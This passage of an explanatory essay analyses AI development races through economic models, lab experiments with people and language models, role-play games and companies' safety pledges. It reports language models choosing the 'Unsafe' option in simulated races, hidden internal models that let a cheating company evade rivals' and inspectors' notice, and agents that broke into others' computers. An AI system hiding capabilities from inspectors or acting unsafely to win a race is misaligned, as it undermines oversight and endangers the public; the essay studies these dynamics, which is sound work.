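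The charge draws on *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), in which the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulation they are under and shape it for their own benefit. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states imposed on trucks in the 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, and so didn't compete with the railway. A truck that served two or more could carry only 7,000.

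Others may support the same rule for honest reasons. Economists call this "bootleggers and Baptists", after the Baptists who wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds and the bootleggers who sold alcohol illegally when the shops were shut.

The American Conservative also compares Amodei's plan for outside checks to the lobbying of American railway companies in the age of rail cartels. The companies wanted a law to make every railway publish its rates, because secret discounts were undermining their agreements to keep prices high. The comparison is good, but the groundwater users of Los Angeles published their pumping figures for much the same reason. Competitors find it easier to keep an agreement when they can see what the others are doing, whether the agreement protects or harms the public.

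A slowdown can be justified even if its proposers profit from it. Bootleggers profit when shops can't sell alcohol on Sundays, but their profits aren't evidence for or against the ban. A proposer's financial interest does make its support weaker evidence that a slowdown is needed. Suppose an AI company would call for a slowdown with 80% probability if the danger were real, and with 60% probability if it were not, because it would make money either way. Someone who thought the danger was 50% likely to be real should then raise that estimate only to about 57% on hearing the call. The case for a slowdown has to rest mainly on other evidence, such as the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings of researchers with nothing to gain. The same discount applies to Andreessen, who invests in AI companies that regulation could hold back.

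Profit can even make a slowdown easier to maintain, because it adds to the shared upside that Askell and colleagues counted in favour of cooperation. The fall in AI stocks after Amodei's essay suggests that investors did not expect a profitable cartel. However, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares, and chipmakers would lose sales in a slowdown even if the AI companies gained.

Stigler's truck example illustrates a way to tell a justified limit from a cartel's. Heavy trucks damage roads, so some weight limit made sense even if the railways profited from it. But a truck does the same damage however many stations it serves, so the Texas rule about stations could only have been there to protect the railways. Similarly, a limit on dangerous AI research should apply to any company that does such research, old or new. A rule that licensed only existing companies would look much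 more like the Texas rule.

Open models are the hardest case for this test. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. This is a real reason for caution, though it also suits the commercial interests of companies that sell access to closed models. Open models can also help defenders. The American Conservative reports that safeguards on Anthropic's models hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack, so Hugging Face had to use GLM, an open Chinese model, instead.

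## Whether the mathematics makes racing inevitable

A payoff table shows what players will do given their payoffs, but not where those payoffs come from. Formal models of the AI race calculate these payoffs from quantities such as the size of the prize, the risk of disaster and the speed gained by neglecting safety. Racing is the only outcome in some models and one of several in others, mostly because the models make different assumptions about what a rival will do.

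### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's s, in which case the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e measures "enmity" between teams. Otherwise there is a disaster and everyone gets 0. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

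If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, all of them choose the same safety level. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous, which costs it ε/n on average. The gain and the loss balance when

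s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Extra rivals and extra enmity therefore make the race more dangerous. A larger µ makes it safer, because skill then counts for more than recklessness.

Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities usually makes things worse. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
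|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, e = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In one example, two teams with e = 1 both know that the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the other team could overtake it with a level just under 0.5, and would then have almost a 50% chance of success instead of getting nothing. The leader can only prevent this by cutting its safety level to 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. A team that didn't know the race was so close would have less reason to take that risk.

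The model leaves out two possibilities that matter for pacing. The teams can't agree to wait, because someone always builds the AI. A team also can't consider a disaster worse than the success of a rival it hates as much as the model allows (e = 1). As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, every firm gets 0 in a disaster. A team with e = 1 that is about to lose therefore has nothing more to lose by gambling. Someone who would rather see a rival win than see humanity die out has different payoffs.

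### When a higher cost makes agreement stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, presents a model in which the danger can vary. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If they choose the same pace, they are equally likely to come first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger of misuse, loss of control or war.

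If its rival keeps to the baseline pace, a country that accelerates raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B) at a cost of c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than the cost, and in an assurance game if it is smaller.

For example, let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so that the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2. The table gives one country's payoffs when c is 1 and when it is 3:

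| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **c = 1: baseline** | 6 | 3 |
| **c = 1: accelerate** | 7 | 5 |
| **c = 3: baseline** | 6 | 1 |
| **c = 3: accelerate** | 5 | 3 |

When c is 1, a country does better to accelerate whatever its rival does. When c is 3, it does best to keep to the baseline pace if its rival does, so an agreement would be stable. An agreement can become stable without any change in the technology if both governments become convinced that acceleration is more dangerous than they had thought. If only one is convinced, the other still accelerates, and the first then has to accelerate too.

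A higher c never removes the racing equilibrium. If the rival accelerates, a country loses c whatever it does, so accelerating is better by 2 whether c is 3 or 10. But a higher c means a country can be less confident that its rival will hold back and still do better by holding back itself. It should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above two-thirds when c is 3, or above one-fifth when c is 10.

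Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, c is 1, and the countries earn the same in the meantime whatever they do. They agree to keep to the baseline pace, and to accelerate for good if either breaks the agreement. A country that cheats gains 2 if AGI arrives before the other responds, which is worth 0.2 on average. This is less than the 1 that cheating makes each country lose, so the agreement holds, even though the one-off game was a prisoner's dilemma. With a 60% chance in each round, cheating would be worth 1.2 and the agreement would fail.

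A round here is the time it takes to notice cheating and respond to it. Faster AI progress makes an agreement harder to keep, and faster inspection makes it easier. Assuming equal earnings makes an agreement look easier to keep, though, because a country that accelerates would probably have better products to sell before AGI arrives.

### Two arguments for inevitability

Dasdan proves that whenever his five conditions hold, the only equilibrium is for every player to accelerate. This follows from the condition that each player does better by accelerating whatever the others do, because anyone holding back would then gain by switching. In RAND's terms, this condition is the assumption that (0.5 − x)(A − B) is larger than c.

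His own examples show how easily one can make this assumption by mistake. He lists bank runs among the cases that met all five conditions until deposit insurance removed the reason to panic. But a depositor wants to withdraw only if other depositors are going to, and is otherwise better off leaving the money in the bank. This makes a bank run an assurance game, so the condition never held. Anyone who classifies the AI race by how frightened its participants are could make the same error.

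Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, has an argument that doesn't assume a small cost. Two states are deciding when to deploy an AGI of value V, and deployment costs I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the state that deployed it keeps all of the value except a share S, which goes to the follower. Otherwise both states lose D. Their expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

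follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead when V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), no matter how large D is. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait.

Let I = 10, S = 0, π = 0.5 and D = 100. Each state prefers leading to following once V is above 20, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only once V is above 120. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region", a term the Lowy Institute's essay also uses. At V = 60, for instance, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 50, so each would rather lead. If D rises to 1,000, the region widens to between 20 and 1,020. Tan therefore expects the race to continue even after a frightening accident.

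Fear of a catastrophe can even speed up the race. Suppose a state thinks its own AGI would be safe with 60% probability and its rival's with 50%. Deploying first then also reduces the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. That reduction is worth 10 if D is 100, enough to offset the whole cost of deployment, and 100 if D is 1,000. So the people most afraid of a catastrophe may have the strongest reason to go first, if they trust themselves more than their rivals. Tan attributes this reasoning to Amodei, Altman and Musk.

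Sharing the prize weakens the pressure to race. In the example with D = 100, the suicide region disappears if the follower receives about 45% of the value.

The comparison leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys for now. At V = 60 and D = 100, each state gets 0 if both wait. If both deploy and have equal chances of being first, each expects to lose 40. A state then does best to wait if its rival waits (0 instead of −30) and to deploy if its rival deploys (−40 instead of −50), so this is also an assurance game. It should wait if it thinks its rival has more than a one in four chance of waiting. If D is 1,000, a chance of about one in fifty is enough. The size of the disaster therefore matters a great deal unless the rival is certain to deploy.

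Tan openly models a race already under way, in which the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". A defender of his model could add that if AGI keeps growing in value, somebody will eventually want to deploy it. Each state would then want to deploy just before the other, so their planned dates would keep moving earlier until both deployed far too early. A promise to wait can't stop this if nobody can punish a state that has already won.

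### Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold

The economists Fudenberg and Koh respond to Amodei's essay in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), asking when two companies that care only about profit would pace themselves without government help.

At every moment each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. The safety threshold is the most capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster is possible only while the more capable company is above the threshold. It can then strike at any time, and it would end both companies' profits for good. The hazard rate λ measures how likely this is, so 0.05 means roughly a 5% chance per year. After a pause, the danger remains until the threshold catches up with the more capable company.

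Each company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

In the simplest case the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. Suppose the companies are level with each other and exactly on the threshold. If they pace together at speed g, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they are never in danger. If they race together, their profits grow at α − β until a disaster strikes. As a multiple of current yearly profit, the two paths are worth

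pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth more than racing when the hazard λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β). If g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.1, racing adds 5 percentage points to yearly growth, so the hazard must exceed 0.05 for pacing to be worth more.

An equilibrium also requires that neither company would gain by breaking away. Fudenberg and Koh prove that joint pacing is an equilibrium when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), which is the same cutoff. A company can't gain by breaking away because its rival sees this and immediately races too, so the company ends up with no more than it would have got from joint racing.

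Racing also remains an equilibrium until λ exceeds (1 − g)α. This cutoff is higher because a company that slows down alone gives up its own growth without the benefit of a slower rival. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, there are three regions:

| Hazard per year | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|
| **Below 5%** | Only racing |
| **5% to 10%** | Racing and pacing |
| **Above 10%** | Only pacing |

If the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing the same value.

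The middle region is like an assurance game. Both companies prefer joint pacing, but neither can get it by slowing down against a rival that always races. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down this way earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit instead of 0.3448, a loss of about 1.5%. Above 10%, a leader on the threshold would slow down even against such a rival, because it gains a period without danger while the rival catches up. A threat to race whatever happens is therefore no longer believable.

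If faster safety research raises g from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%, because companies have less extra growth to gain by racing. Better safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, as well as making AI safer.

Pacing becomes harder if the companies have already gone far past the threshold. With r = 0.25 and a hazard of 8%, two companies that are level with each other would pause if safety could catch up within about 1.2 years. If it needed longer, they would keep racing, because during a long pause they would lose growth and still be exposed to disaster. So a company can sincerely prefer pacing at the threshold but refuse to pause once it is well past it.

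The cutoffs also don't tell us how much risk the public should accept. A hazard just under 5% a year adds up to a nearly 40% chance of disaster over ten years, yet these companies would still race, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would pace more readily if they also counted the harm to society. If they don't, a government has reason to slow them down.

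### What hidden models do to an agreement

Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag of L years before a new capability earns anything or a rival can see it. A company that cheats can now race unseen for L years and build a lead that its rival never closes. With the same numbers as before, pacing is sustainable with a lag of up to about 4.3 years if the hazard is 8%, 1.1 years if it is 6%, and half a year if it is 5.5%. If the hazard is above 10%, pacing is sustainable with any lag, and if it is below 5%, pacing isn't sustainable even with a very short one.

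Fudenberg and Koh point out that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting on AI models before their release. Their own model supports Amodei's first step, but only in the middle region. If the companies think the danger is small, they will race even with inspectors present.

Armstrong and colleagues reached a seemingly contradictory result, that information raises the danger, but the teams in their model choose once and can't respond to one another, so they learn only how close the race is. In the newer model, a company also learns whether its rival is still pacing. An inspector could report that a company is complying without revealing exactly how capable its models are, which would provide most of the benefit with less risk.

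### Where the two results part

Tan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's reach different results because they differ on whether one player's restraint can affect what the other does. A disaster hits both players equally in both models, so the shared harm can't explain the difference. Tan takes the rival's deployment as given, so a state that waits faces the same risk of disaster and also loses the prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a company that holds back can expect its rival to do the same, and one that stops holding back starts a race that endangers its own profits.

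A version of the cancellation also appears in two of the other models if the rival races regardless. In RAND's model, the cost c drops out of the comparison only when the rival accelerates. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that is level with a rival that won't stop can't reduce the danger by stopping, because the rival's capability keeps the world above the threshold. The cancellation therefore applies to rivals who can't be influenced, not to shared catastrophes in general.

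Whether a rival can be influenced depends partly on how suddenly someone can win. In Tan's game, deployment ends play immediately, so the rival has no time to respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, a lead builds gradually and never eliminates the rival. The real race would be closer to Tan's game if recursive self-improvement could turn a few months of hidden progress into a decisive advantage, and closer to Fudenberg and Koh's if rivals can keep catching up, as they have so far.

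### Four outcomes for two states

Roussel and colleagues, from KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and other institutions, work out when the two rival states in their model would race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, losing to a rival whose system is safe is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. The capability gap between the states and the uncertainty about the technology determine each state's chance of winning.

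If two evenly matched states both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, assuming the winner takes everything (W = 1) and there is little uncertainty. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time, but each win carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), where C is the harm of a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win. Mutual pausing is stable if C is above about 1.6, because the expected payoff from racing is then below the 0.5 expected from pausing. A state would pause even against a racing rival only if C were above 8.9.

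The table gives the four possible outcomes. In the last column, the leading state would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

| Outcome | Stable behaviour | Level states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Preemption** | Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| **Trust** | Both pause or both race | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| **Subversion** | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
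| **Safe Harmony** | Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

With C at 2, two evenly matched states could agree to pause. If one were well ahead, the other would race, because it would probably lose otherwise. A smaller prize for winning makes a pause easier. If the loser keeps 30% of the benefits, the figures for evenly matched states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty about the technology also helps, because neglecting safety then adds less to a state's chance of winning.

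A column in The New Indian Express interprets Amodei's essay as describing Subversion, since he expects China to keep racing and wants to limit its chips. The column objects that Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. The formulas support this. If the leader's chance of winning rises from 88% to 99%, the value of C at which the laggard would pause rises from 3.6 to 4.1, so chip limits would not make the laggard more willing to stop. They would make it much less likely to build a dangerous system first, because its chance of winning by racing against a paused leader falls from 38% to 4%.

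The model makes pausing look more attractive than it would be in practice. If both states pause, one of them still wins by building a completely safe superintelligence, an outcome no real moratorium could promise. The model also ends when one state succeeds, although the loser might go on to build its own system. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe, so its involvement is a reason to check the assumptions closely.

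### Which quantities decide the matter

Racing is inevitable in these models if the players believe the danger is too small to outweigh the gain. In RAND's model and Tan's, it is also inevitable if they are certain that their rival will race, but in Fudenberg and Koh's and Roussel and colleagues' a great enough danger can make a player hold back even then. If the danger is large enough and a rival may respond to restraint, joint restraint can be stable, although joint racing often remains possible too. Which case applies depends on a handful of quantities, and measurements of them are scarce:

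| Quantity | Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Extra prize for coming first** | A larger one favours racing | Estimates of AI's total value, but not of the gap between first and second |
| **Danger created by racing** | A larger one favours pacing, except in some models when the rival is certain to race | Surveys of researchers' opinions |
| **Speed gained by neglecting safety** | A larger gain favours racing | The models assume a figure |
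| **Speed of safety research** | Faster research favours pacing | No agreed scale |
| **Time before a rival notices cheating** | A longer delay favours racing | Inspectors could measure it |

Abraham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could be worth $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. But countries would have little reason to race, even for that much, if the one in second place could buy or copy most of the value.

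Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% risk in their model after looking at several surveys. It therefore has a firmer source than most of the numbers, but it is a judgment rather than a measurement, and The New Indian Express incorrectly calls it a survey median. In one of the surveys, of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction or permanent loss of control. Other modelers have even less evidence for the hazard rate, since nobody has watched companies race above a known safety threshold and counted the disasters.

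Financial accounts might eventually show how much a company's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. The delay before rivals notice cheating is the easiest quantity to change, because companies could let inspectors in earlier. While everyone is racing, it is harder to learn whether a rival would respond to restraint, although experiments with people and AI models offer some indirect evidence.

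## How people and AI models play race games

Researchers have put students, online volunteers, AI professionals and language models into simplified races and recorded what they did. They use these games because nobody can run a controlled trial on real AI companies to see whether one would respond to another's restraint.

### A race between strangers

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. About 340 played to the end. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development, then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Against a Safe rival, Unsafe earned 2.4 points and Safe earned 1; against an Unsafe rival, Unsafe earned 2 and Safe earned 0.6. From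 the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. Losers kept their points, but a winner who had always chosen Unsafe lost everything with a probability of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time ran half that risk.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 58% of the time. The rate was 64% when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. The data did not support the predictions Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, and those who took bigger gambles in a separate task were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

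The best predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe was the rival's previous move. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. Given the overall rate of 58%, this means players chose Unsafe roughly 67% of the time after an Unsafe move and 46% after a Safe one. The researchers found this pattern while exploring the data, so it is weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction. The effect was less than half as large and just missed statistical significance in their planned analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout.

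The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When both companies had just played Safe, players who had fallen behind did choose Unsafe more often. But among players who had just played Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to play it again.

The players were 28 years old on average and could earn a bonus of at most £5. Their behaviour can show that competition makes people take risks even without a special taste for risk or a stake in the industry, as a structural explanation predicts. But it can't show how much risk a chief executive would accept when he could lose his company, his reputation and possibly his life. The loser is also safe in the game, so a frightened player could let the rival win, whereas an AI catastrophe might kill both. The game also has no customers who punish recklessness. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous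 Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) presents a related theoretical model in which customers sometimes find out that a company has ignored safety and refuse its product.

### Language models in the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on a version of the experiment with AI players. For *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had each of seven language models play the two-player game against itself in 30 races. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, came closest to the human rate of 56%, and Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

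The models also differed in how they responded to the risk. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices over whole races (the human figures leave out the first round):

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans** | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 100% | 80% | 70% |
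| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 reacted more sharply than any of these, choosing Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

A model can match the human average without playing like a person. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of each player's race into eleven patterns. The human players showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two. At every level of risk, some people hardly ever chose Unsafe and others nearly always did. This variety is some evidence against the claim that replacing a company's leader would change nothing, since people in identical positions ran their companies very differently. A defender of the claim could answer that real markets would have driven out the cautious companies, and that a game of about nine rounds is too short for this to happen.

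Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. In the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, extra rivals steadily increase risk-taking, which did not happen here. However, adding a company also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so these races are a poor test of the formula.

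These results are weak evidence that the models were playing strategically. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. A model may therefore choose Unsafe because it has miscalculated. Wording also strongly affected the models' choices. Describing a company's boss as a bold risk-taker instead of a very cautious one raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

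These results provide almost no evidence about how chief executives or heads of state behave. At most, they give leaders reason to be careful about asking a language model whether to race, because the phrasing of the question may determine the answer.

### A disaster that strikes everyone

The race game leaves out the shared harm of a commons, which climate researchers have built into their experiments. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, divided 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at 10 cents each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. The students first made nonbinding proposals for a target and nonbinding pledges of how many chips they would buy. Each then bought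 chips once, without seeing the others' purchases.

An equal share is 15 chips, which costs €6. A student who expects the other nine to buy their shares does best to buy one too, since not buying would save €6 but lead to a loss of €15. If the others buy nothing, buying a share is pointless. The game is therefore an assurance game. Ten groups knew both the threshold and the loss, while another ten knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. Of these 20 groups, 18 avoided the disaster. In each of the other two, one student caused the failure by buying far fewer chips than pledged.

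The other 20 groups knew only that a spinning wheel would later set the threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 chips. One more chip then reduces the chance of disaster by at most one percentage point. That reduction is worth up to 15 cents to the student who buys the chip, who also gets the usual 5 cents, but once the cheap chips have run out, a chip costs €1. The same chip is worth up to €2 to the whole group. Each student therefore does better by leaving the expensive chips to others, as in a prisoner's dilemma. On average these groups pledged more than 150 chips but bought fewer than 80, and the disaster struck all 20 groups.

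AI developers are in the same position as these last groups. Nobody knows how capable a system can become before people lose control of it, and a company can believe in the danger but also believe that its next model won't cause it. The signers of the July letter could agree that a dangerous point exists, but not on where it is. Both companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model know exactly where the safety threshold is, which may make joint pacing look easier than it is.

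Better knowledge would help only if it were fairly precise. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted that cooperation would shift sharply from success to failure once uncertainty passed a certain level, and their follow-up experiment strongly supported this. With the payoffs of the 2012 game, that level is a range of about 16 chips, for example from 142 to 158. Within a range that narrow, a student who leaves out one expensive chip raises the chance of disaster by more than six percentage points, and the expected loss is greater than the chip's price. Still, groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups facing no threshold, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

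The size of the disaster matters too. If it had cost each student €95 instead of €15, every expensive chip would have paid for itself, even though the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test losses that large. Human extinction would be far worse for a chief executive than losing €15 was for a student, so the AI race could remain an assurance game despite the unknown threshold. For that to happen, leaders must believe in the danger and think that their own restraint would noticeably reduce it. The leader of one of two or three top companies can more easily believe that their restraint matters than a student in a group of ten can.

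Actual diplomacy gives some reason to think the experiment's results apply to heads of state. In 2009 governments agreed that global warming should stay below 2 °C, then pledged cuts that Barrett and Dannenberg considered almost certain to miss the target. But governments negotiate for years and can respond when others fall short, while the students had only one chance to buy, so cooperation may be easier for states than the experiment suggests. It may be harder in an AI race, because AI developers and governments expect a large prize for coming first, whereas no student stood to gain by beating the others.

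### Acting out the race

Some people who work on AI have played the roles of government and company leaders in a game called Intelligence Rising. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, they choose policies and research projects, some of them secret, until at least one team can build AI that would transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A dice roll then helps decide whether that AI is safe.

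Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. The players included students, think-tank staff, insurers and, in four sessions, people from AI companies. In at least ten sessions, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance.

Cooperation was hard, and usually came only after a government had nationalised a company or formed a partnership with one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give frequencies in words like "usually" and "often" because they were summarising what three facilitators remembered, helped by written records for 17 of the 43 sessions. When the teams published their research, the companies almost always raced. They told governments how important safety was, but often neglected it in their own work. One typical move was for the team playing Microsoft to sign a treaty against advancing the most capable AI and then carry on in secret.

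The timing of talks seems to have mattered a great deal. Negotiations that began when transformative AI was almost finished usually failed. Teams often broke their hurried agreements, and cyberattacks or military force followed in the closing minutes. Players had the best chance of a good outcome when they recognised the danger early, built trust over several simulated years and then agreed a treaty with thorough inspections.

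The three facilitators also helped design the game and judged the effects of players' moves. They deliberately built it so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, so it is unsurprising that companies raced. The link between early trust and good outcomes may also partly reflect what the facilitators thought plausible. Players know that the session will end within hours and that they won't be left with a reputation for breaking treaties, so they have more reason to cheat at the end than real governments would. None of the in-person sessions took place in China, and the facilitators noticed that even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other.

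In role-playing, players can spy, lie and bomb, rather than only choose between Safe and Unsafe. Role-playing is useful for finding ways an agreement could fail, but not for estimating how likely the US or China is to fail in any of those ways.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Fernández Domingos and Han's payoffs make it possible to check which game their players were in. The table gives the expected points of a player who sticks to one choice for the whole race, against a rival who does the same:

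| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| **60%** | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| **90%** | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, both players do slightly better if they both race than if they both hold back, so there is no dilemma. At 60% and 90%, the game is an assurance game, because each player's best reply is to match the other's choice of Safe or Unsafe. The game would be a prisoner's dilemma only at a maximum risk between about 13% and 51%, and no one played it in that range.

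However, players could change their choice every round, which brought back a temptation to cheat. Suppose the rival plays Safe throughout a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%. A player who chooses Unsafe just once finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, but runs a 10% risk of losing everything. That is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying Safe. The temptation disappears if the rival notices and plays Unsafe once in response, which restores the tie.

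The players' behavior fell between the two games, somewhat closer to the assurance game. They raced more when their rival had just raced, as people in an assurance game should, although people who play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly also tend to copy each other. But almost half of them raced even after their rival had played Safe. The role-players who signed treaties and broke them in secret fit the prisoner's dilemma better. Barrett and Dannenberg's students behaved as expected in both games, cooperating when a known threshold made it an assurance game and failing to cooperate when an unknown threshold made it a prisoner's dilemma. Because the experimenters chose the payoffs, their results can show how people tend to play each game, but not which game the AI companies are playing.

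## What companies did when safety cost them speed

Several AI companies slowed some of their work in 2026, and they had far more at stake than players in an experiment. If the companies are in an assurance game, rivals should hold back when they see one company do so. If market pressure drives the race, restraint should be brief, involve little sacrifice, and end when a competitor closes in or a large bill comes due.

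Most of the year's pauses are poor tests of either prediction because they followed security failures. A company whose agents have just broken into someone else's computers has reasons to stop whatever its rivals do, such as lawsuits and the risk of a repeat. A company's decision to give something up for safety, or its refusal to, is a better test when no security failure prompted it.

### Pledges that depend on being ahead

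In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to hold back any model that tests showed to be too risky until the company had adequate safeguards. It also promised to define each level of danger before its models reached the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections before publishing everything it had promised about the fourth level. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that the 2023 version was outdated.

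In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

If two companies both follow this rule and are level, neither pauses, however dangerous their models are. If one is well ahead, it pauses only until the other gets close. Ostrom's water users promised instead to hold back as long as most others did, and that kind of promise can bring everyone to a stop. The February policy is good evidence for the market explanation, because a company wrote into its rules that its restraint would end when its lead shrank.

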